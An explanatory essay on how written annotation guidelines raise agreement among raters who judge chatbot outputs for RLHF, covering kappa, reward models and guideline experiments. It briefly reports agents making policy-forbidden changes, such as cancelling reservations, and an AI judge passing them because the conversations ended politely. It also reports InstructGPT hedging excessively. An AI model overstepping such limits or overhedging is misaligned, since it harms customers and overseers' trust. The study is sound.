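# How Annotation Guidelines Create Agreement Among the Raters Who Judge AI Outputs

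## Raters, guidelines and the measurement of agreement

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on judgements of their outputs. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads an output and labels it, scores it or picks it over an alternative. Raters usually follow a guideline, a set of written instructions on how to judge, which may be a few lines or a long document with definitions, examples and special cases. The people who write guidelines usually work for the developer or for a vendor that supplies the raters.

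Two raters who read the same output often disagree. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake or misread the task. In other cases, both understand the task but want different things from a good answer. Their disagreement then reflects a contested choice, meaning a question on which informed people differ because of their values or interpretations. A guideline can reduce both kinds of disagreement by clearing up confusion and by settling contested choices before any rater sees an item. Either effect raises the score for how often raters agree.

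### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen after two glasses of wine, and a rater chooses between two of the chatbot's answers. One says that an ordinary dose is usually fine for a healthy adult and mentions stomach pain as a warning sign. The other says that alcohol and ibuprofen both irritate the stomach and recommends asking a pharmacist first.

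That choice is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes as the dominant way of fine-tuning language models on people's preferences. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system built on the language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers the contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons.

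The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward *r*. For a pair in which the rater preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability that a rater would choose *w*. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's reward pulls ahead. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. No rater supplies the reward at this point; the reward model stands in for them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, do without a separate reward model but still train on comparisons of the same kind.

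If raters regularly pick the answer that sends people to a pharmacist, the finished system will send more people to pharmacists, including people whose questions no rater ever read.

The wording of a guideline can affect which answers raters choose and, through those choices, how the trained model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT's answers hedged too much. When it was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. They suspected the cause was their instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning modesty about what one knows. Raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this by training a second system under different instructions, but they called for more study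 of how instructions affect the data and the model.

### What a guideline contains

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers buy comparisons from data vendors. After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on instructions, which Lambert calls intricate documents with "extensive details, corner cases, and priorities". The table gives an invented example of each common form, written for questions like the one about ibuprofen.

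| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Definition | "A helpful answer lets the user decide what to do without having to ask anyone else." |
| Worked example | "Question about cold medicine and beer: prefer the reply that explains the risk to the reply that only says 'see a doctor'." |
| Priority order | "If one answer is safer and the other more useful, choose the safer one." |
| Rubric | "Score each from 0 to 2: names the risk; gives warning signs; uses plain language." |
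| Rule list | "The answer does not call any mix of alcohol and medicine safe. Followed or broken?" |

Real guidelines mix these. The InstructGPT instructions define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", give examples under each (an answer should not assume that "football" means the American game), and explain what to do when the three conflict. A rubric or a rule list breaks the judgement into parts, so somebody also has to decide how to combine the parts into a verdict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends policy-specific guidelines and rule-level labels for cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

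The invented definition in the table favours the direct answer about ibuprofen, while the invented rule favours the answer that refers the user to a pharmacist. Both are prescriptive because they require raters to apply one stated view. Under a descriptive instruction, raters would give their own views.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. Imagine two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

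| | Rater 2 picks first answer | Rater 2 picks second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks first answer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks second answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. But two people choosing at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

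Expected agreement is calculated from each rater's totals. If the raters' picks were unrelated, both would choose the first answer in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and both the second in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which makes 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). A negative kappa means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

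Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters screen 100 answers for dangerous content. One flags four, the other flags three, and only one answer is flagged by both. Their raw agreement is 95%, because they agree on that answer and on the 94 that neither flagged, but kappa is only about 0.26. For reasons like this, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) advises against reporting raw agreement alone.

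Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the approach to more. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, as 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It can be used with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with numerical scales on which small differences between ratings should count less than large ones.

Krippendorff considered data reliable at an alpha of 0.8 and unreliable below 0.667. On another scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". Klie and colleagues note that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis, but they are still a useful check on raw percentages, which include chance agreement. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues called quite high for such a complex task. If each comparison is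 a choice between two answers that win equally often, raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

### Why developers want agreement

Researchers mostly treat agreement among annotators as a sign of good data. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those that used human annotators, 52% reported some measure of agreement, usually to show the quality of the finished dataset. Agreement is used in the same way in AI training. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, tests the reliability of its labels on 300 samples. Agreement was close to 80% among the human raters and as high as 90% between humans and AI raters, which the paper takes as evidence that the AI labels reflect human preferences.

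Cost is another reason to care about agreement between raters. Most InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, because paying several people to judge the same pair costs more. A developer who pays for one judgment per item needs some assurance that another rater would have given the same one.

Consistent labels are also easier for a reward model to learn from. If all ten raters prefer the first ibuprofen answer, the training formula keeps pushing the two answers' rewards apart. If seven prefer it and three do not, the best fit is a modest gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. If the raters split five to five, the best gap is zero, and the model learns nothing about which answer to favour. A single reward per answer also cannot record that the raters fell into two camps, one wanting directness and the other caution. Conflicting labels can also do harm. In early experiments for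 *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the models to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. Performance improved substantially with data that was well structured, verified and guided by clear annotation protocols.

Developers therefore try to raise agreement in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by how often they matched the researchers' labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that current practice is to filter out items that provoke a lot of disagreement or give them less weight. The standard advice that Klie and colleagues collect is to label a batch, measure agreement, and retrain the raters or rewrite the guideline if the score is too low. If raters cannot reliably tell two categories apart,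 one remedy is to merge them.

Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Raters who use the word differently are not really disagreeing about an answer, and a definition would fix the problem. But the definition has to pick one meaning, and raters who had a different one in mind then have to score something else. Klie and colleagues count labels as accurate if they adhere to the guidelines and the desired outcome. They caution that high agreement is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. It shows that the process is reliable, but not that the guideline captures the right thing.

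### Whose approval the labels record

In an ordinary dataset, such as one that labels place names in news articles, the choice of definition may matter only to specialists. It matters more when the labels set the standard for how an AI system should behave.

Researchers disagree about what it means for an AI system to be "aligned", but in practice many of them judge by outputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that scientists largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so much current research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find the same idea in the InstructGPT work, where a model counts as aligned if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want, though the two groups may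 want different things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment can be tested only against a target fixed in advance, and that people disagree about what the target should be.

If approval defines a good output, some person or group, here called the "reference evaluator", has to do the approving. *Approval directed agents*, a thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, gives a clear early version of this idea. In it, an agent called Arthur chooses each action by estimating how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate it "if he considered it at length". The standard is the considered opinion of one identifiable person with plenty of time.

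RLHF relies on paid raters, rather than a single overseer, to apply instructions that other people wrote. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the paper that popularised "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria for AI assistants, leaves open whether the system should be aligned to users, developers or humanity at large. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method can align a system to a specific "human reference group". The influences they named on InstructGPT included the raters, themselves, because they wrote the instructions, and the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the prompts.

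The rater with the two ibuprofen answers thinks the direct one is better, but she picks the pharmacist answer because the guideline forbids calling any mix of alcohol and medicine safe. In the data, her label looks the same as a sincere preference. Coyne would describe her as extending the designers' judgement to a case they had no time to decide themselves, rather than offering independent evidence or speaking for the public.

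How do guidelines raise agreement, and how much of the increase comes from settling contested choices rather than removing confusion? Whose judgement does the trained system then learn from the labels? How much of this can anyone outside a company check? Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the whole process.

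## Why a written rule raises agreement whichever way it decides

When a developer adds detail to a guideline and kappa rises, raters may now understand the question in the same way, work more carefully, or follow an instruction on a point where they used to differ. Most guidelines have all three effects to some degree, and kappa measures only their combined effect.

### Three sources of higher agreement

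Clarification helps when raters have been answering different questions. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes how three raters learned to spot enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion) in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. The unstated part had to be politically controversial, but the first instructions defined that only loosely. On the first 36 tweets, the raters' alpha was 0.018, about chance level. The team then had raters write out each premise and conclusion, and later listed the subtopics that counted, with examples. On the third set, alpha was 0.454.

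A guideline can also reduce plain error. On the fourth set of tweets, alpha fell back to 0.310, and the researchers traced the drop to one rater whose answers went off topic for several tweets in a row, mostly towards the end of a set. They suspected fading attention or overload. A checklist or a worked example may prevent some of these mistakes, and many projects also test the raters. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, admitted only annotators who reached a kappa of 0.65 in a qualification round, and paused and retrained anyone who later slipped. All 14 passed the first test. Such a threshold catches careless raters, but it would also catch a careful rater who read the comments differently from everyone else.

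In the third case the raters understand the question, read carefully and still differ, so they need a rule to reach agreement. *On the Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection* (Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues, 2023) gives examples. Six annotators sorted sentences from English and Italian news into subjective and objective, as a first step in fact-checking. They had trouble with sentences such as "He looked like he was on the verge of crying." The team ruled that statements of emotion count as objective, because a fact-checker can neither verify them nor restate them more neutrally. Quotations also count as objective, since the annotators are judging only the article's author, while speculation and intensifiers like "so damaged" count as subjective. Researchers studying how news stories sway their readers might well have made the opposite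 ruling on emotions, and their raters could have agreed just as often.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a guideline clarifies the task or sets a rule. The list of subtopics for the tweets cleared up confusion about scope, but writing it required someone to decide what counted as "controversial." As Pastor and Oostdijk note, the list also narrowed the range of acceptable answers.

### One hundred comparisons

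An invented example shows how much a rule alone can raise agreement. Two raters judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is plainly better and both raters choose it. In the other 40, one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless, like the two answers about ibuprofen and wine. On these 40 pairs, each rater independently picks the more harmless answer with probability 0.6.

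Both raters pick the harmless answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the helpful one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree on 52% of the contested pairs. Over all 100 pairs, agreement is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.808. If the better, or more harmless, answer appears equally often in first and second place, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.808 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.62.

Now the developer adds one line to the guideline: "If the answers conflict, put harmlessness first." Raters follow it 95% of the time on the contested pairs, so two raters agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of those pairs, and kappa for the whole set rises to 0.92. Agreement and kappa would be the same if the line had been "put helpfulness first" and raters had followed it equally often.

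| Guideline | Agreement | Kappa | Contested pairs that one rater labels "harmless is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80.8% | 0.62 | 24 of 40 |
| Harmless first | 96.2% | 0.92 | 38 of 40 |
| Helpful first | 96.2% | 0.92 | 2 of 40 |

The algebra makes the reason plain. If *q* is the probability that a rater picks the harmless answer, two raters agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)².

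Agreement depends on the square of *q*'s distance from one half, so it is the same whether *q* is above or below by that distance. A rule with no merit, such as "choose the answer with fewer letters", would also produce a kappa of 0.92 if raters followed it as faithfully and the shorter answer appeared first in half the comparisons.

The two sets of labels would train very different systems. Without a rule, a reward model fits the labels best when it scores the harmless answer in each contested pair log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the helpful one. Under "harmless first", that difference rises to log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Under "helpful first", the helpful answer scores higher by the same amount. A rater from one team and a rater from the other would agree on only 63.8% of the same pairs, for a kappa of 0.28. But developers seldom have reason to run that comparison, because each team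 measures agreement among people who have read the same guideline.

Real raters would be less consistent than this. They might resist one of the rules, and the two kappas would then differ. That difference would reflect how readily people follow each rule, not how good the rule is.

### Reliable labels and valid labels

Social scientists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, in content analysis, where coders follow written instructions to sort newspaper articles, speeches or other texts into categories. A procedure is reliable if it gives the same results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, splits reliability into stability (one coder gives the same answers on another occasion), replicability (different coders working separately give the same answers) and accuracy (the answers match a trusted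 standard). Trusted standards are rare, so researchers usually test replicability. Elsewhere he called reliability "only a prerequisite to validity".

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a rater that was consistent but often inaccurate. An AI model judged 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 cases confirmed by human annotators, an agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The AI judge passed at least 10 of the 11. It was judging from the conversation, which could end politely and smoothly even when the agent had made a forbidden change.

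Whether the labels in the 100-comparison example are valid depends on what the developer says they measure. If they are meant to record which answers people prefer, both rules do badly, because raters without a rule would have chosen the helpful answer in about 16 of the 40 contested pairs. If they are meant to record which answers the developer's policy requires, either rule gives good labels for a developer whose policy matches it. The problem arises when a developer collects labels that record its policy but describes them as recording what people prefer.

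*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists seven "myths" about human annotation, the third of which is that detailed guidelines help. Aroyo and Welty had found that more precise guidelines remove disagreement but do not improve quality. They call this "perfuming the agreement scores", because the guidelines make annotators choose labels they may not think are right.

One example comes from a 2002 project on extracting facts from text. Annotators had to mark relations between people and places in sentences such as "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." On one clear reading, Lewinsky is not in the capital. But the guideline required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so the correct label was that she is located there. Annotators who followed the guideline would have agreed with one another, even though many readers would call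 their label false.

Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement can be informative. In their work on medical texts, every annotator saw a "treats" relation in a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence describing how, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The disagreement shows that the second sentence is a poor example of the relation, and a guideline that forced one answer would have hidden this.

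Aroyo and Welty support their claim about guidelines with experience and examples like the Lewinsky sentence, not with an experiment that compares short and long guidelines. The examples show that a rule can produce agreement on a bad label, but not how often this happens. Many rules in a long guideline may be harmless or useful.

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) make a narrower case from within content analysis in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. Some texts give too few clues to their meaning, some support several meanings at once, and some fit more than one category equally well. Coders who disagree about such texts have found something true about them, and researchers who narrow the instructions until everyone agrees risk "buying reliability at the cost of validity". Pastor and Oostdijk offer some early support. Models they trained on the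 spread of annotators' labels did better than models trained on the majority label, and the improvement was largest on the tweets that divided annotators most.

### The refinement loop

Guidelines rarely reach raters in their first draft. Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, set out the usual way of improving them:

1. Write short, clear definitions of the categories. Include an "I don't know" option so that nobody has to force a text into the wrong one.
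2. Have at least two experts label the same 40 to 50 texts without seeing each other's answers.
3. Calculate kappa.
4. Discuss the disagreements and look for vague definitions. Add categories or merge them if necessary.
5. Rewrite the guideline and have the same experts label again.
6. Repeat until kappa is high enough, then use the final guideline for the whole dataset.

Two rounds are usually enough, in their experience. They call a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but give 0.8 as the generally recommended minimum.

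Other teams describe much the same procedure. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, tells its researchers to "repeat pilot until stable agreement". *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, calls for revision until disagreements fall within an acceptable range. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, put the stopping rule into symbols for an AI model that labels diseases and other terms in medical abstracts. If IAA*ₖ* is the agreement score after round *k* and τ is the target, the process stops when

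IAA*ₖ* ≥ τ or IAA*ₖ* ≤ IAA*ₖ*₋₁.

In the second case the latest revision has brought no improvement, and the researchers discard it.

Kim and colleagues compare their AI model's answers with gold labels, which are answers that human annotators had already settled and that the researchers treat as correct. They can therefore judge each revision of the guideline by how well the model matches those labels, as well as by consistency. When a team compares raters only with one another, as is common when no gold labels exist, it keeps revisions that make the raters agree more. It would reject a revision that brought the guideline closer to its purpose but made it harder to apply.

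The 40 contested pairs can show how this goes wrong. Suppose the guideline author wants raters to choose the harmless answer only when the user faces a real risk, as in 20 of the 40. Under one draft, raters must weigh the likely harm to this user against what the user would lose without a direct answer. This takes judgement, and raters reach the intended answer 80% of the time. The other draft's rule is "harmless first", and raters follow it 95% of the time.

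With the first draft, a rater labels 92 of the 100 pairs correctly on average (60 clear pairs and 32 contested ones), and kappa is 0.74. With the second, the rater labels only 80 correctly, because the rule is wrong about half the contested pairs, but kappa is 0.92. A team that requires a kappa of at least 0.8 would reject the first draft, even though it produces more correct labels.

Something similar may have happened on a small scale in the subjectivity project. Average kappa rose from 0.39 in the first pilot to 0.53 in the second. In the second pilot, three of the six annotators read the sentences in the order of the article, and the other three read them in random order, without context. Kappa was 0.38 with context and 0.53 without. Ruggeri and colleagues recommended labelling without context, partly because agreement was higher and partly because context adds work and is sometimes unavailable.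 Those reasons are sensible, though groups of three are very small. But the annotators who saw the whole article may have disagreed because they had more to interpret, and that disagreement lowers kappa whatever its cause.

Merging categories can also remove disagreement. If raters cannot agree whether an answer is "evasive" or "cautious", a single category for both spares them the choice but loses the distinction. Merging does not always raise the agreement score, though. When Pastor and Oostdijk merged unstated premises with unstated conclusions, alpha rose from 0.412 to 0.454 on the third set but fell from 0.100 to 0.018 on the first.

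Raters who talk through their disagreements in the discussion step may also come to share an understanding that they never write down. Krippendorff wants coders to work independently, using identical written instructions "and only these". He warns that if coders discuss how to interpret the instructions, settle doubts by consensus or receive undocumented training, agreement will be "deceptively higher", and other people with the same instructions may be unable to reproduce it.

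Several recent projects do some of what he warns against. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which evaluates AI advice, two raters score ten practice responses and then meet to establish "interpretive alignments" on recurring ambiguities. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of voice assistants, the three raters also met after a practice round and agreed how to read the unclear parts of the rubric. The rubric's wording stayed the same, and the team kept only informal notes of what the raters had agreed. For *RoboJudge* (2026), which covers AI-generated robot videos, reviewers gave raters feedback over four practice rounds, and exact agreement on a five-point scale rose from 32.8% to 52.9%. Some of that increase presumably came from raters learning the rubric, though some may have come from their learning what the reviewers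 liked.

Adding a new annotator can show how much of a team's shared understanding is in its written guideline. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same answer on whether stigma was present for 62% of items. In the next round a new person replaced one of them, and the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may simply be unusual, but the written guideline had clearly not conveyed where the others drew the line. *ShiJianBench* had a better result: two annotators who had not helped to write its guideline scored 30 conversations and reached agreement scores of 0.9 on one dimension and 0.78 on the other. Such a result shows that people who did not write a guideline can apply it, but not that the guideline is right, because they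 could apply "helpful first" just as well as "harmless first".

### The case for deciding by rule

None of this makes unguided labels better. The raters who picked the harmless answer 60% of the time might belong to two camps with settled views, or they might be undecided and answer differently if asked again. Either way, two raters drawn from a large pool would agree on the contested pairs 52% of the time on average, but undecided raters have no firm opinions for a rule to suppress. Baden and colleagues object to forced agreement, but even they count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable. Much of the disagreement among unguided raters would fail that test.

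Fairness is another reason to write the rule down. Most InstructGPT comparisons went to a single rater, so without a rule the label on a contested pair depends on which rater received it. Two users who ask the same question in the same circumstances can reasonably claim the same treatment, and a written rule gives them that. It also lets critics read and dispute the standard being applied.

A developer who leaves the rule out still favors one side. In the example, unguided labels give the harmless answer a reward lead of 0.41 on every contested pair. A chatbot trained hard towards higher reward will give that answer far more often than 60% of the time. The majority of whichever people the vendor hired therefore overrides the 40% who preferred the helpful answer, and nobody has had to state or defend the policy. This seems to me the best reason for writing contested choices down.

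Some tasks need a single policy regardless of what raters think. A fact-checking tool has to either pass a sentence on for verification or rewrite it first, and it needs a consistent way to decide which. Kim and colleagues see guidelines as the product of a long effort to turn an application's needs into labelling rules, without which even experts label the same text differently. On this view, the annotators in the subjectivity project were helping to build part of a tool, and their private opinions about emotional sentences were irrelevant.

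These are good reasons to have a rule, but neither they nor a high kappa is a reason to choose a particular one. A priority order like the one in the InstructGPT instructions needs its own justification, such as evidence about what happens to users who receive each kind of answer.

### Evidence that would tell the sources apart

The most useful addition would be to ask raters, for each pair, not only which answer the guideline requires but also which they would choose themselves. Agreement should rise on both questions if a definition has cleared up a confusion, but only on the first if a rule has settled a contested choice, with the second staying near 60 to 40. Raters who have just studied a rule may come to agree with it, so a developer could put the second question to a separate group who have seen the definitions but not the rule. Röttger and colleagues ran a related experiment on hate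 speech, giving groups of annotators different instructions for the same posts.

Having raters judge the same contested pairs again a few weeks later helps to identify noise. If they often change their answers, they probably had no settled view, but if the same people take the same sides, they disagree about which output is better.

The pattern of disagreement also helps distinguish careless raters from raters with different values. Careless raters make mistakes on easy items as well as hard ones, whereas raters with different values differ mostly on contested items, where others share their answers. Aroyo and Welty collected labels from 10 to 15 or more people for each sentence and looked for workers who regularly differed from the crowd and rarely agreed with anyone else. They first set aside the least clear sentences to avoid penalising workers for disagreeing over material that would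 divide any group.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) uses a simpler version of this reasoning. The study used about 50 pilot items to repair the guideline, then had five people label each item separately and kept the remaining disagreements. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper cites as evidence that the guideline was clear. This evidence is rather weak, because an ambiguous sentence in a guideline usually has two plausible readings and would split the raters into two groups, not five.

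If raters recorded the reason for each label, it would be much easier to measure how much of their agreement comes from the rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose that annotators mark only which clauses of the guideline apply to an item, and that a fixed table convert those clauses into a label. For the contested pairs, a rater would mark "the first answer is safer but less useful", and the table would convert that into a preference for the first answer.

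A developer could then count how many labels depended on the priority rule. Anyone with the data could also reverse that line of the table and see which labels changed, without hiring raters again. In the example, about 40 of the 100 would change. When Ruggeri and colleagues wrote the proposal, they knew of only one earlier project, on antisemitic tweets, whose annotators had to record which part of a definition they were applying.

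## Experiments that change the instructions and keep the items

The calculations with 100 invented pairs assumed that raters follow a rule faithfully. Researchers can test that assumption by giving the same items to separate groups of raters and changing only the instructions. If the groups are similar, a large difference in their labels probably comes from the instructions.

### Three sets of instructions for 200 posts

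In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this kind on hate speech. They randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not.

The researchers asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and told its members to ignore what others might think. They asked a second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, gave them detailed guidelines, and told them to disregard their personal feelings. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, which described hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

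| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The raters would have reached most of their 73.90% agreement by chance. Their kappa of 0.20 equals (0.739 − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* is the agreement expected by chance, so *e* is about 0.67. Chance agreement is that high when raters use one of two labels about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

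If each of the 20 raters gave the same label to 80% of the posts but picked those posts at random, a typical post would split them 16 to 4, and 66% of the possible pairs of raters would agree about it. With a 17 to 3 split, 73% of pairs would agree. The people who gave their own views therefore agreed only slightly more than random labellers would have. With the detailed guidelines, raters agreed more often than they would have if every post had split them 19 to 1. Chance agreement was about 71% in that group, so a change in how often raters used each label does not explain the jump in kappa.

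The own-view raters and the detailed-guideline raters answered different questions and had different amounts of guidance. The short-definition group helps separate these two differences. Its raters answered the question about criteria with very little guidance, and they agreed no more than the own-view raters did. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their raters. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who receive little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. The short definition leaves each rater to decide what is "abusive", and that may be what they disagree about.

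The control is imperfect because, in the prompts in the paper's appendix, only the detailed-guideline group is asked to disregard personal feelings. That request may have contributed to the higher agreement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since a person who sets their feelings aside still needs some other basis for an answer.

Röttger and colleagues took the posts from an older collection and kept only those on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They also put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting this to increase disagreement. These choices make the experiment a good test of whether written instructions can produce agreement on contested items. An ordinary sample of posts, many of them obviously harmless, would probably not show a rise in agreement as large as the one from 0.20 to 0.78.

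### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

The experiment illustrates a distinction that Röttger and colleagues want dataset creators to make. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to be subjective, so the labels work like a detailed survey of individual beliefs. Prescriptive annotation discourages subjectivity and has raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines. The terms come from linguistics and ethics, as in a descriptive grammar, which records how people speak, and a prescriptive grammar, which sets rules for how they should.

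They think the right approach depends on what the data is for. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while an engineer whose system has to enforce a social media company's content policy needs prescriptive ones. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels then neither capture a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. Of the 11 abusive-language datasets they reviewed, they could not clearly place two in either category, and one of those two supplied their 200 posts.

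The distinction changes how to read an agreement score. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that raters have misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate, and either problem needs fixing. In descriptive annotation, a low kappa may only mean that people hold different beliefs. The own-view group's 0.20 is therefore not a failure, because those raters had no common standard to meet.

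Getting a representative picture of people's beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One project collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Prescriptive annotation needs fewer raters, but somebody has to choose the belief the raters will apply, and may overlook people outside the majority when choosing it.

### Definitions that change labels without raising agreement

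An earlier German study also found that a short definition did little to improve agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 people 20 tweets about the European refugee crisis. Twenty-five of them were randomly assigned to see Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start of the survey and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. All participants judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness on a six-point scale.

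Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every group and question, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Expertise had not helped much either, since the researchers knew the published definitions and their alpha was only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets.

The definition did change some answers. People who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who did not. Those who saw the definition also gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition.

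That may be so, but Twitter's definition was itself a prohibition, beginning "You may not". People who had just decided that a tweet broke the rule might have thought the next question was about enforcing it. On either reading, the definition affected people's answers about what ought to happen, but they still disagreed about as much as before.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) compared rival definitions of the same term, whereas Ross and colleagues had compared one definition with none. The 354 participants, all in the United States, each read six news articles from a set of 300 and rated them from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different concepts in the literature, each in a short and a long version. "Linguistic bias", for instance, could mean biased word choice, grammar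 that manipulates who appears to be acting, or demeaning labels.

Participants rated the articles' linguistic bias at 3.77 on average when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar and 2.97 when it was about labels. The definitions also shifted the averages for gender, political and context bias, but by much less. Longer versions of the definitions made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, raising the average by about a quarter of a point. Ratings from four AI models given the same definitions generally shifted more than people's did.

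People given the same definition still often disagreed. Alpha was 0.39 overall, 0.35 for the short versions and 0.40 for the long ones. It ranged from 0.56 for political bias to 0.11 for gender bias. Two people who rated the same article under the same definition were 1.36 points apart on average, a wider gap than the 0.8 points between the highest and lowest averages for linguistic bias. The concept behind a definition, which Wessel and colleagues call a primary driver of divergence, mattered more than the definition's length but explained at most 4.4% of the variation in ratings.

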